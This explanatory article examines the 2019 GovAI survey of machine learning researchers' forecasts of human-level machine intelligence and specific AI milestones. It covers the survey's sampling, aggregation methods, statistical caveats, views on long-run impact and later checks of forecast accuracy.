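# Forecasts of AI progress in the 2019 GovAI survey of machine learning researchers

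## Who was asked in 2019, and how were their answers turned into forecasts?

In the autumn of 2019 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and its partners asked machine learning researchers when they expected machines to match people at almost all paid work. Machine learning, in which programs learn from data, has produced most recent progress in artificial intelligence (AI). Their combined answers gave an even chance of such machines by 2060. That date is the best-known result of the survey, which Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). The researchers also forecast when AI would reach milestones such as writing a bestselling novel, and said how good or bad they thought human-level machines would be for humanity.

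The 2060 date combines 289 separate forecasts, so it may not be a year that any respondent named. Some of the choices made in combining them matter a good deal for how to interpret the date.

### The team and the earlier survey

According to GovAI, Allan Dafoe, then an associate professor at Oxford, founded the centre in 2018 as part of the university's Future of Humanity Institute, and it became an independent non-profit in 2021. Dafoe is one of the paper's seven authors and was working at the AI company DeepMind by the time the paper came out. Baobao Zhang, the first author, worked at GovAI and Syracuse University. Noemi Dreksler and Markus Anderljung were also at GovAI, Lauren Kahn at the Council on Foreign Relations, Charlie Giattino at Our World in Data and Michael Horowitz at the University of Pennsylvania.

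The 2019 survey followed up on one that Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, ran in 2016 with Dafoe, Zhang and Owain Evans. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the answers of 352 researchers, 21% of the 1,634 contacted. Much of the interest of the 2019 survey lies in comparing it with the earlier one. Dafoe and Zhang worked on both, and the 2019 team drew its respondents from the same two conferences and kept the same basic question formats. This makes the surveys easier to compare, but it also means that the 2019 survey is not an independent replication. If the sort of researcher who answers these emails has unusual views about the future, both surveys are biased in the same way.

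The 2019 questionnaire covered much more than forecasts, and two papers on its other topics were published first, both in 2021. One reported AI researchers' views on the ethics and governance of their field. The other, *Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021), examined which countries the researchers would consider moving to and why. The typical respondent spent 17 minutes on the whole questionnaire, which left little time to deliberate over each forecast.

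### The two samples

Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 2,652 people who had published at the 2018 meetings of ICML and NeurIPS, two leading machine learning conferences. These newly contacted researchers make up the cross-sectional sample. Respondents filled in the survey between 16 September and 13 October 2019. Because of a technical error, some received a version with questions missing, so the team sent a corrected questionnaire, which respondents completed between 10 and 14 March 2020.

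In all, 524 people replied, or 20%. Rather fewer gave forecasts that anyone could use:

- 214 did not answer the forecasting questions.
- 12 gave probabilities that did not rise with time. (If there is a 40% chance of something happening by 2030, the chance of it happening by 2040 cannot be 30%.)
- 2 typed something unintelligible where a number should have been.

That leaves 296 people, 289 of whom made a forecast about human-level machine intelligence. The 2060 date is therefore based on forecasts from about 11% of the researchers the team approached, compared with the 20% who replied. The 20% figure is slightly uncertain. Zwetsloot and colleagues also report 524 replies, but they count the 2016 respondents among the people contacted, which gives a total of 3,030 and a response rate of 17%.

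To check whether the people who replied were unusual, the team looked up public information about them and about 446 randomly chosen non-respondents. (Anderljung, in a comment on Stein-Perlman's *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), credits Zhang and Dreksler with this work.) Respondents were more likely to work in academia (80% against 68%) and had a lower average h-index (14 against 20). A researcher has an h-index of 14 if 14 of their papers have at least 14 citations each. A third of respondents were still doing a PhD, against a fifth of non-respondents. Respondents were therefore somewhat more junior and more academic than the field as a whole, but Zhang and colleagues saw no worrying bias, which seems fair for the characteristics they could look up.

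However, opinions about AI can't be looked up. The comparison also treats all 524 people who replied as respondents, including the 214 who gave no forecasts. A researcher who thinks it silly to put a date on human-level machines may well have answered everything else and left the forecasting questions blank.

The panel sample is much smaller. The team recontacted all 352 respondents from 2016, of whom 84 (24%) replied, and could match 49 of those 84 to their own earlier answers. As far as the team knew, nobody had recontacted the same people for a survey of AI forecasts before. Two surveys of different people may give different dates simply because the people differ, and a panel removes that explanation.

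The panel had its own slant. Only 14% of those who replied had taken their first degree in Asia, compared with 29% of those who did not. In 2016 Grace and colleagues had found that researchers with Asian degrees expected high-level machine intelligence decades sooner than those with North American ones, so a panel short of them would probably lean late. (When Zhang and colleagues put all the background variables into one regression, none of them significantly predicted who replied.)

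The paper appeared on 10 June 2022, about 32 months after most of the answers came in. OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in between, so the paper reports what researchers thought before GPT-3. Dreksler, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as NoemiD, promised there that the results of the next surveys would be out "a lot faster".

### The questions

Zhang and colleagues use the abbreviation HLMI for two different things. The cross-sectional sample forecast *human-level* machine intelligence, while the panel forecast *high-level* machine intelligence, with the 2016 wording kept so that people's new answers could be compared with their old ones.

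| | Human-level (2019 definition) | High-level (2016 definition) |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks | Every task |
| Machines must beat | The median person paid to do the task in 2019 | Human workers |
| Must machines be cheaper? | No | Yes |
| Tasks to ignore | Those that law or culture reserves for humans, such as jury service | Those where being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service |
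| Assumption about science | None | It continues without major negative disruption |

Under the human-level definition, a task was economically relevant if it was in O\*NET, a widely used database of the tasks that existing occupations involve.

High-level machine intelligence is the harder target. Machines that could do 95% of the tasks in O\*NET better than the typical paid worker, but at ten times the cost, would count as human-level machine intelligence and fall well short of high-level. All else equal, forecasts for human-level machine intelligence should therefore be earlier. The difference in the last row of the table should have the opposite effect, because respondents in the cross-sectional sample had to allow for wars and other disasters that the panel could set aside.

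Grace and colleagues based their 2016 definition on one from a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, but deliberately made it stricter. Müller and Bostrom's definition only required a machine to carry out most human professions about as well as a typical human. The 2019 definition is between the two in strictness.

Each respondent saw the question in one of two framings. In the fixed-years framing, people in the cross-sectional sample gave the probability that HLMI would exist in 10, 20 and 50 years. In the fixed-probabilities framing, they gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The panel saw the same framings, except that the longest fixed period was 40 years instead of 50. *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2016) attributes the 40 to a typo, which the 2019 team had to repeat to keep the answers comparable.

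In both surveys, respondents who started from fixed probabilities gave markedly earlier dates than those who were given the other format, though a perfectly consistent forecaster would express the same beliefs in either. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance on which format leads to more accurate forecasts, so they combined the two, and Zhang and colleagues did the same.

### From three answers to one curve

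Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. To turn these into a forecast for the whole group, the authors needed a cumulative distribution function (CDF), a curve that starts at zero and shows the chance that the event has happened by each date.

They began by fitting a curve of a standard type, the gamma distribution, to each person's three points. Two numbers define a gamma curve. The scale θ stretches it along the time axis, so that doubling the scale doubles every date. The shape k governs its form: with a higher shape the curve stays low for longer and then does most of its climbing over a relatively short stretch. The probability that the event has happened within t years is

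F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx

where Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at exactly 100%. For each respondent a computer searched for the shape and scale with the smallest sum of squared gaps between the curve and the three answers. (This is the least squares method. With two numbers to adjust and three points to hit, the fit is usually close but not perfect.)

Zhang and colleagues combined the individual curves using the median parameters method. They took the median of all the shape parameters and, separately, the median of all the scale parameters, then drew the gamma curve with those two values. Since the two medians may come from different people, the group curve may not match anyone's forecast.

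They estimated the margin of error by bootstrapping. They drew a random sample from the actual respondents, allowing repeats, recomputed the group curve, and did this 10,000 times. The 95% interval is the band containing the middle 95% of the resulting curves. It shows roughly how much the forecast depends on which researchers happened to reply, not a range of dates within which HLMI has a 95% chance of arriving.

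The 2016 team had combined its curves differently, by the mean probabilities method: for each year, take the probability on every person's curve and average them. An invented example shows what difference this makes. Suppose there are only three respondents, Ana, Ben and Chloe, and all of their curves have shape 2. Ana's has a scale of 10 years, Ben's 20 and Chloe's 100. (With shape 2 the formula simplifies to F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/θ)e^(−t/θ), so anyone with a calculator can check the figures.)

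| | Years until 10% | Years until 50% | Years until 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (scale 10) | 5 | 17 | 39 |
| Ben (scale 20) | 11 | 34 | 78 |
| Chloe (scale 100) | 53 | 168 | 389 |
| Median parameters method | 11 | 34 | 78 |
| Mean probabilities method | 9 | 37 | 244 |

Here the median parameters method returns Ben's curve, while the mean probabilities method gives a much flatter one. After 37 years, Ana's curve is at 88%, Ben's at 55% and Chloe's at 5%, so the average is about 50%. After 244 years, Ana's and Ben's curves are at almost 100%, but Chloe's is only at 70%, so the average has just reached 90%.

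The two 50% dates are close together, but the first curve takes 67 years to climb from 10% to 90% and the second takes 235. Averaging includes the disagreement between the three people in the group forecast, whereas Ben's curve contains only Ben's own uncertainty. A steep median parameters curve therefore does not show that the researchers agreed with one another.

If Chloe were far more sceptical, with a scale of 1,000 years, the median parameters method would give the same forecast, because Ben would still be in the middle. Under the mean probabilities method, the 50% date would move only from 37 to 40 years, but the 90% date would move from 244 years to about 2,440. In a sample of 289, no single person has that much influence, but a group of sceptics slightly larger than a tenth of the sample would. The real data do contain extreme answers. Among 27 panel members who had named dates for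 fixed probabilities in 2016, the median time to a 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 97 years, and the mean was over 11,000.

The authors had not originally planned to use this method. In their published pre-analysis plan, a statement of how they would analyse the data, they had committed to the mean probabilities method. Such plans are meant to keep researchers from choosing whichever method gives the nicest result. The authors disclosed the change and also reported the results of the planned method. For the 2019 data, the two methods give very close 50% dates, so there is little reason to suspect that the switch produced the 2060 date. The switch does make 2019 different from the other surveys in the series, because *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) continued to average individual curves for the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

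Zhang and colleagues gave several reasons for switching to the median parameters method. It is simpler to compute, less sensitive to outliers, and less affected by the tendency of averaged probabilities to bunch towards the middle. These reasons are sound enough, but the support looks weaker for their further claim that there is evidence the method produces more accurate forecasts. One of the works they cite is Joe Tidwell's dissertation, *Evaluating Methods for Modeling and Aggregating Continuous Distributions of Forecaster Belief* (2017). According to Tidwell's summary, the best group forecasts came from a mixture of individual distributions fitted with a Bayesian model, which sounds closer to averaging people's curves than to taking the median of their parameters. Tidwell also found that gamma curves tended to over-fit, matching people's answers more closely than simpler exponential curves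 did but predicting events less well.

The gamma curve also assumes, under both methods, that someone will eventually build such machines, because it always rises to 100%. A researcher might instead think there is a 30% chance that nobody ever will. In the fixed-years framing, they might answer 5%, 15% and 40%, and the fitted curve would still rise to 100%. In the fixed-probabilities framing, they would have to name a year for 90%, even though they think the probability will never exceed 70%.

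The authors acknowledge this and suggest that it partly explains why their group curve is so steep. It cannot explain why their curve is steeper than the mean probabilities curve, which starts from the same individual gamma curves. But it is a good reason to distrust the far end of both curves. Tidwell warned that forecasts of events long after the last date people gave a judgment about depend heavily on the model's assumptions. For everyone in the cross-sectional sample who got the fixed-years framing, that last date was 50 years away, or about 2069.

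## When did the researchers expect human-level machine intelligence, and what did they expect of it?

In the group forecast for the cross-sectional sample, human-level machine intelligence had a 10% chance of existing by 2034, a 50% chance by 2060 and a 90% chance by 2107. The question covered only the 50 years to 2069, so the 2107 date deserves much less trust than the other two.

On the same curve, the probability of human-level machine intelligence is 5% by 2030, 18% by 2040, 34% by 2050 and 73% by 2080. As a group, the researchers thought it unlikely to arrive within a decade or so, but gave roughly even odds that it would arrive within the career of someone then doing a PhD.

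Zhang and colleagues worked out dates in the same way for the 2016 survey and for the panel:

| Chance that HLMI exists | New respondents, 2019 (human-level) | All respondents, 2016 (high-level) | Panel, 2016 (high-level) | Panel, 2019 (high-level) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2034 | 2032 | 2037 | 2042 |
| 30% | 2047 | 2045 | 2050 | 2060 |
| 50% | 2060 | 2058 | 2062 | 2076 |
| 70% | 2076 | 2074 | 2077 | 2097 |
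| 90% | 2107 | 2106 | 2105 | 2134 |

### Three dates for the 2016 forecast

The table gives 2058 as the 50% date from the 2016 survey, but Grace and colleagues reported an even chance of high-level machine intelligence within 45 years, or by 2061. The dates differ because Zhang and colleagues combined the same answers using the median parameters method instead of averaging the curves.

Grace (2017), in *Some survey results!*, gave a third date, 2057. It is based on the median answer of the people who saw the fixed-probabilities framing, which was 40 years, apparently counted from 2017. This is the best figure to compare with older surveys, which used the same framing and mostly produced dates between 2035 and 2050.

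The choice of method matters little for the 50% date but more for the early part of the curve. Averaging put the 10% date only 9 years away, in 2025, while the median parameters method puts it in 2032. When the same method is used for both surveys, the 50% date moved two years later, though comparing the new paper's 2060 with the old paper's 2061 would suggest that it moved a year earlier.

Zhang and colleagues used randomization tests to check whether the two-year gap was more than noise. Such a test assumes that it made no difference which survey a person took. If that were true, shuffling the labels "2016" and "2019" among all the respondents and redrawing the two group curves would usually produce a gap about as large as the real one. A computer repeats this many times, and the p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a gap at least as large as the one observed.

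The authors measured the gap in two ways. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest vertical distance between the curves at any date, was 4.3 percentage points. The Wasserstein metric is roughly the total area between the curves. The p-values were 0.648 for the first and 0.597 for the second, so random shuffling would produce a gap at least this large about 60% of the time. The data therefore give no reason to think that the two forecasts differ, but they don't show that the forecasts are the same, especially since the two groups were forecasting different things. The tests covered only 2019 to 2080, which leaves out the 90% dates.

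### The people who answered twice

The 49 panel members' forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved later between 2016 and 2019. In 2016 they gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2062, which was 46 years away, and in 2019 they gave it the same chance by 2076, which was 57 years away. The chance they gave to its arriving by 2050 fell from 31% to 18%.

On the same two tests, the p-values for this shift were 0.101 (Wasserstein) and 0.111 (Kolmogorov–Smirnov). Chance alone would produce a shift this large about one time in ten, which misses the usual standard of one in twenty. Zhang and colleagues think the small size of the panel is the likely reason. That is plausible, since the two panel curves are up to 19 percentage points apart, more than four times the gap between the main samples. But small samples also produce large shifts by chance more often, so the size of the gap is only weak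 support for this explanation.

Each panel member saw the same framing in both years. The two groups' answers, before curve fitting, showed quite different patterns.

| Median answer | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed probabilities (27 people)** | | |
| Years until a 10% chance | 17 | 20 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 47 | 40 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 97 | 100 |
| **Fixed years (22 people)** | | |
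| Chance within 10 years | 2% | 1% |
| Chance within 20 years | 10% | 4% |
| Chance within 40 years | 22% | 10% |

Forecasts barely changed between 2016 and 2019 among the 27 people who named dates for fixed probabilities. Their median 50% date moved from 2063 to 2059, while their 10% and 90% dates moved a few years later. The 22 people who gave probabilities for fixed numbers of years ahead became much more sceptical, and their median probability fell by half or more at every horizon. The real fall is slightly larger than it looks, because each horizon ended three years later in the 2019 survey, and someone whose views had not changed should have given a slightly higher probability the second time.

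For each group, the authors ran a clustered Wilcoxon signed-rank test. This ranks the changes in people's answers by size and checks whether the increases outweigh the decreases, while accounting for each person having given three answers. The p-value was 0.86 for the fixed-probabilities group and 0.03 for the fixed-years group. The second result would normally count as significant, but running two tests raises the chance of a false positive. The standard correction for this, Holm's method, would require the smaller p-value to be below 0.025, and the unrounded figure is slightly above that, at 0.0257.

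The later date therefore comes mainly from 22 people and depends heavily on how the gamma curve extends their answers. Half of them gave high-level machine intelligence a chance of 10% or less by 2059, the last year in their question. Nobody in this group named a 50% date, so for most of them it had to be extrapolated far beyond the answers they gave.

This can have a large effect. For a respondent who gave exactly the median answers of 2016 (2%, 10% and 22%), the best-fitting gamma curve reaches 50% after a little over 80 years. For one who gave the median answers of 2019, it reaches 50% after roughly 150 years. A fall of 12 percentage points at the 40-year mark becomes a delay of about 70 years. Taking medians across all respondents dampens this effect in the group forecast, but the shift from 2062 to 2076 is still weak evidence that researchers in general had grown more sceptical.

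### What predicted individual answers?

The panel's answers also show the framing effect. The 2016 team had randomly split these people into two groups. In 2019, the median person in one group thought there was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 40 years, while the median person in the other thought there was a 10% chance.

The 2016 survey had shown the same pattern on a larger scale. AI Impacts reported that people given fixed probabilities gave a median of 40 years for a 50% chance, while people given fixed years gave a median probability of 30% at 40 years. Grace also found the effect for most tasks and occupations, and in earlier trials on workers recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. So the effect is not limited to AI researchers, and the gamma curves cannot fully explain it because it appears in the raw answers.

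Zhang and colleagues measured the effect in the cross-sectional sample with regressions that predicted the log of the number of years until each person's 50% date. They report that the fixed-probabilities framing made timelines 57% shorter, and that people with a first degree from Asia had timelines 49% shorter than those with one from North America.

Both figures are too high, because the paper treats the regression coefficients as percentages. The regression predicts the logarithm of the number of years, so a coefficient of *b* multiplies the number of years by e^*b*. The coefficient for framing was −0.570, and e^(−0.570) is about 0.57, so the fixed-probabilities framing made timelines 57% *as long*, or 43% shorter. If a researcher in the fixed-years group had a 50% date 60 years away, the regression would predict 34 years for a similar researcher in the fixed-probabilities group, while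 the published percentage would imply 26.

For Asian degrees the correct figure is about 38%. (The paper attributes its 49% to a regression on demographic variables alone, where the coefficient was −0.472. It matches the −0.495 in the fullest regression better, but that converts to only 39%.)

These effects are still large. The regional gap was even wider in 2016, when Grace and colleagues found that respondents with first degrees from Asia expected a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those with first degrees from North America. The gap has little to do with where people work now, since 39% of the 2019 respondents had taken their first degree in Asia but only 12% worked there.

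Zhang and colleagues ask anyone who cites these regressions to add that none of the significant results would remain significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The regression with the most variables had 16. If none had any real effect and they were independent of one another, there would be a better than even chance that at least one would look significant at the 5% level. A second regression, on work experience and background, illustrates this risk, since its only significant predictor was whether a person's answer about their familiarity with AI safety was missing.

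However, the framing effect and the regional gap also appeared in 2016 and 2023. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found 50% dates 17 years away under one framing and 34 under the other, and an 11-year gap between respondents with Asian degrees and everyone else. It seems reasonable to trust the direction of both effects but be wary of their exact size in 2019.

Citation counts, years since graduation and working in academia made no significant difference to researchers' timelines. Those who expected human-level machines to be good for humanity did not expect them sooner. The researchers may not have realised how much they disagreed. Grace noted that in 2016 more than half of those asked guessed that they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about timing.

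Another change of wording in 2016 had affected forecasts even more than the choice between asking for years and asking for probabilities. Some respondents forecast when machines would be able to do particular jobs, and then when they would be able to do *all* jobs better and more cheaply than people. Their averaged curves reached 50% after 122 years, compared with 45 years for high-level machine intelligence, even though machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace pointed out that in the fixed-years framing, the median probability at 20 years was 10% for all tasks and 0.01% for all jobs, a thousandfold difference.

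The 2019 survey defined human-level machine intelligence in terms of tasks. If it had used occupations instead, the headline date might well have been several decades later.

### Good or bad for humanity?

For the last forecast, respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and divide 100% between five possible long-run effects on humanity. Zhang and colleagues pooled the two samples for this question, giving 373 answers. The expected impact did not differ significantly between respondents given the human-level definition and those given the high-level one.

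| Long-run impact | Score | Median probability, 2016 | Median probability, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing) | 2 | 20% | 20% |
| On balance good | 1 | 25% | 27% |
| More or less neutral | 0 | 20% | 16% |
| On balance bad | −1 | 10% | 10% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | −2 | 5% | 2% |

The 2019 column adds up to only 75% because medians, unlike each person's own answers, do not have to add up to 100%.

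The authors also calculated an expected value for each respondent by multiplying each probability by its score and adding the results. They reported an overall value of 0.59, compared with 0.52 in 2016 (p = 0.08). Both values are about halfway between neutral and "on balance good". One of the paper's figures labels 0.59 as a median, but the regression behind the p-value compares means, which were 0.52 and about 0.61. Among the 68 people who answered this question in both years, the average hardly changed.

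So the typical researcher was mildly optimistic. But the expected value is a poor measure of how much danger people saw, because a chance of flourishing cancels out an equal chance of extinction. A researcher who gave a 60% chance to "on balance good" and 40% to neutral would have an expected value of 0.6. So would one who gave 60% to "extremely good", 10% to neutral and 30% to "extremely bad", which means something like human extinction.

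Eleven percent of respondents assigned all their probability to the two good outcomes, leaving none for a bad one. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be overconfidence, which seems right given how little anyone knew about the long-run effects of a technology that did not yet exist.

The median probability of 2% for an "extremely bad" outcome understates the group's concern, because the mean was 7%. If half of the respondents gave 2% or less, the other half must have given at least 12% on average. Answers for "extremely good" were also skewed. The paper gives means of 18% for neutral and 16% for "on balance bad", which, together with the average expected value, imply a mean of around 30% for "extremely good", compared with a median of 20%.

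## What did they forecast for particular tasks, and what has happened since?

Respondents expected many of the milestones well before the 2060 date, so those forecasts can be checked much sooner. Zhang and colleagues gave each respondent three milestones at random. Each milestone received 36.5 forecasts on average, ranging from 25 for composing a Top 40 song to 45 for the Putnam Competition, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates.

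Eighteen of the milestones came from the 2016 survey. The paper's text mentions four new ones, but its table of forecasts lists five: finding a serious software vulnerability, winning a hacking final, driving better than the median person, assembling an IKEA chair, and beating human speed records in open-world video games.

### Did the milestones come nearer?

Of the 18 milestones included in both the 2016 and 2019 surveys, 13 had an earlier forecast date in 2019, meaning the date by which respondents gave the milestone a 50% chance of being reached. The date for matching the best human entrants in the Putnam math competition fell from 2059.9 to 2030.6. The date for writing a *New York Times* bestseller fell from 2058.8 to 2034.1, and the date for proving publishable theorems fell from 2056.0 to 2044.1. The authors suggest that the bestseller forecast may reflect recent progress in language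 models.

In 2016, respondents estimated when a task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. In 2019, they estimated when it would be "achieved and made public". Labs don't attempt everything they could do, so the new wording should produce later dates. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that if the date forecast for a milestone was earlier in 2019 than in 2016, beliefs must have changed.

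That would be right if nothing else had changed. But the headline also depends on how the authors combined the answers:

| Milestone | 50% date, median parameters method (2016 → 2019) | 50% date, mean probabilities method (2016 → 2019) | Median years until 50%, fixed-probabilities framing (2016 → 2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam Competition | 2059.9 → 2030.6 | 2050.3 → 2031.8 | 35 → 12.5 |
| Bestselling novel | 2058.8 → 2034.1 | 2049.5 → 2034.8 | 30 → 15 |
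| Publishable theorems | 2056.0 → 2044.1 | 2059.8 → 2041.8 | 50 → 20 |
| All Atari games | 2033.7 → 2024.3 | 2025.3 → 2023.0 | 10 → 4 |
| Reading aloud like a voice actor | 2025.8 → 2024.8 | 2025.4 → 2023.2 | 10 → 3 |
| Top 40 song | 2038.9 → 2031.2 | 2027.9 → 2028.0 | 10 → 5.5 |
| Any LEGO set | 2035.3 → 2028.4 | 2024.8 → 2026.8 | 10 → 9 |
| Simple Python code | 2031.4 → 2028.3 | 2024.7 → 2027.6 | 10 → 10 |
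| Folding laundry | 2024.1 → 2026.2 | 2022.1 → 2025.8 | 5.5 → 10 |

Under the mean probabilities method, which the authors had originally planned to use, the forecasts moved nearer for only 7 of the 18 milestones. Using this method reverses the direction of change for six milestones: assembling LEGO, composing a Top 40 song, writing Python code, transcribing speech, recognising an object from a single example, and explaining moves in a computer game.

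The LEGO task, which the paper cites as an example of growing optimism because its date moved seven years closer, shows what went wrong. In 2016, the median respondent in the fixed-probabilities framing gave 10 years for a 50% chance that a machine could assemble any LEGO set, and the median respondent in the fixed-years framing gave a 58% chance within 10 years. So the typical respondent in both groups expected it by about 2026, but the median parameters method puts the 2016 forecast at 2035.3. Similarly, the typical answers for Atari in both framings pointed to 2026, but the method gives 2033.7.

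This can happen because the method takes the median shape and the median scale separately. Suppose half of the respondents have curves with a shape of 1 and a scale of 10 years, which reach 50% after about 7 years. The other half have curves with a shape of 10 and a scale of 1 year, which reach 50% after about 10 years. The median shape is then 5.5 and the median scale is 5.5 years. A gamma curve with those values takes about 28 years to reach 50%, although every respondent's own curve gets there within about 10.

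Something like this probably made several of the 2016 dates too late, but the 2019 date for LEGO is about what the raw answers suggest. If only the 2016 date were corrected, the LEGO forecast would have moved slightly later between the surveys instead of seven years earlier.

Under the fixed-years framing, respondents gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead in 2016, and for 1, 5 and 10 years ahead in 2019. Ten years was therefore the shortest period in 2016 and the longest in 2019. If people tend to give low probabilities for the shortest period and high ones for the longest, their ten-year forecasts will seem more optimistic in 2019 even if their views haven't changed.

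The raw answers fit this explanation well. The median probability at 10 years rose for all 18 milestones, including from 40% to 90% for phone banking and from 55% to 80% for folding laundry. But respondents who saw the fixed-probabilities framing, which used the same 10%, 50% and 90% in both surveys, thought these two tasks were further away than respondents had in 2016. The median time until a 50% chance rose from 6 to 8 years for phone banking and from 5.5 to 10 years for folding laundry. The 10-year window ended three years later in the 2019 survey, which should have raised the fixed-years answers a little, but hardly by 50 percentage points.

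The fixed-probabilities answers are the cleanest comparison available, though they still include the change from "feasible" to "achieved". In these answers, 7 of the 18 milestones also come nearer after allowing for the 3.35 years between the surveys, though they aren't exactly the same seven. Five milestones come nearer on every measure: the Putnam, the bestseller, theorems, Atari and reading aloud.

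The researchers seem to have become much more optimistic about some of the hardest intellectual tasks. Their forecasts for the Putnam, the bestseller and theorems changed too much for the method to explain, even though each median comes from only 15 to 22 people. There is little sign of a general shift across the whole list of tasks.

The significance tests were inconclusive too. Zhang and colleagues tested all 18 milestones jointly, measuring the gap between curves in the same two ways as for HLMI and combining the results by three methods. With the Wasserstein metric, two of the methods gave p-values of about 0.003 and the third gave 0.066. With the two-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the p-values ranged from 0.17 to 0.55.

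Among individual milestones, the Wasserstein test found p-values below 0.05 for Atari, the Putnam and grouping images of unfamiliar objects. Holm's correction for running 18 tests would leave only Atari and the image task. (The paper says that none of the three results held on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, but its own table gives p = 0.01 for the Putnam there. That result wouldn't survive the correction either.)

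The panel does not support the headline finding. Its 41 members forecast the same milestones in both years, and a joint test found no significant change. In the fixed-probabilities framing alone, the waits they predicted became longer (p = 0.04). The stricter wording could explain this, and each milestone has fewer than ten pairs of forecasts, so the result is weak evidence.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

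Zhang and colleagues compared the forecasts with events up to 1 January 2022. They used the group curves to simulate how many milestones should have happened by then. The 2016 forecasts implied 3.92 milestones on average, and two had happened. The 2019 forecasts implied 1.65, and one had happened.

Neither gap was statistically significant, but this test was easy to pass. The 95% range for the 2019 forecasts ran from zero to four, so the forecasts would have passed even if the actual count had been zero.

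One of the two successes was Pluribus, a poker program from Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University. It beat top players at Texas hold 'em in July 2019, about two years before the date by which the 2016 respondents gave this a 50% chance. The other was Agent57, a DeepMind program that beat the human benchmark on Atari games in March 2020, about six months after most of the 2019 respondents answered. They had given this a 25% chance by 2022.7 and a 50% chance by 2024.3.

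A single early arrival is not strong evidence against the forecasts, though it looks bad. They put the expected number of milestones reached by 2022 at between one and two, without specifying which. The 2016 forecast for Atari, 2033.7, looks much worse, but a good part of that error comes from the aggregation method.

Levermore (2023), writing for AI Impacts, scored the forecasts for all 32 narrow tasks in the 2016 survey, using the median answers from the fixed-probabilities framing. The survey counted a task as feasible if a lab could build a system to do it within a year, so Levermore compared the forecasts for the first five and a half years with what AI had publicly done by February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. The researchers had expected about nine tasks to be feasible, and Levermore found that ten were. Some of these verdicts required judgement, and Levermore gave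 a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15 for the true number.

The probabilities also held up reasonably well:

| Chance the researchers gave | Number of tasks | Number that had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10–49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50–89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 |

Levermore summarised the forecasts' accuracy with a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability given for each task and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

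The researchers scored 0.21. (Another version of the post, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023), gives 0.19, but applying Levermore's scoring rule to the table of verdicts gives 0.21.) Levermore calculated that the researchers would have scored worse, between 0.26 and 0.29, if they had expected every task 1.5 times later or sooner. Levermore therefore thought they had done fairly well.

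A tougher comparison is with someone who gave every task the same 28% chance (nine tasks out of 32), who would have scored 0.22. The researchers were therefore about right on the number of tasks, but their score gives little evidence that they knew which tasks would come first.

Some of this is due to the scoring. Levermore rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability in the question, so if researchers gave a task a 10% chance of being achieved within 5 years and a 50% chance within 10, their forecast counted as 10% for any date in between. Levermore acknowledged that this was unfair to the researchers.

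The result also depends on how individual milestones are judged. Levermore counted the Atari milestone as not met, while Zhang and colleagues counted it as met. They may have disagreed because Agent57 beat a standard benchmark, but the milestone required *all* Atari games. Changing the Atari verdict worsens the score to 0.24, barely better than answering 50% to everything.

Levermore thought that by February 2023 AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in text generation and coding, and more slowly in game playing and robotics. The median forecast was 10 years for transcribing speech, writing Python code and answering open-ended questions, and AI did all three sooner. It had not achieved the milestones for StarCraft, Angry Birds or folding laundry, for which the median forecasts were between 4 and 5.5 years.

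The 2019 respondents made a similar mistake. They gave only one of the 18 shared milestones, Angry Birds, a 50% date before February 2023. By Levermore's count, four milestones with later dates had already been reached by then: writing Python code, transcribing speech, explaining game moves and grouping unfamiliar images.

Scoring the forecasts again would be a much stronger test. The median answers from 2016 gave 28 of the 32 tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible by the middle of 2026. In the 2019 forecasts, 11 of the 23 milestones reach a 50% chance before the end of 2026.

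### Ten milestones and what would count as meeting them

The table gives the median-parameter dates for ten of the milestones. Levermore scored only tasks from the 2016 survey, so three of the new milestones have no verdict.

| Milestone | 50% date, 2016 | 50% date, 2019 | Levermore's verdict, February 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best humans at Angry Birds | 2020.6 | 2022.8 | Not met |
| Find a serious software vulnerability | Not asked | 2024.8 | Not scored |
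| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2024.1 | 2026.2 | Not met |
| Win the DEF CON hacking final | Not asked | 2027.9 | Not scored |
| Write simple Python code | 2031.4 | 2028.3 | Met |
| Drive better than the median human | Not asked | 2028.8 | Not scored |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2059.9 | 2030.6 | Not met |
| Compose a Top 40 song | 2038.9 | 2031.2 | Not met |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2058.8 | 2034.1 | Not met |
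| Prove publishable theorems | 2056.0 | 2044.1 | Not met |

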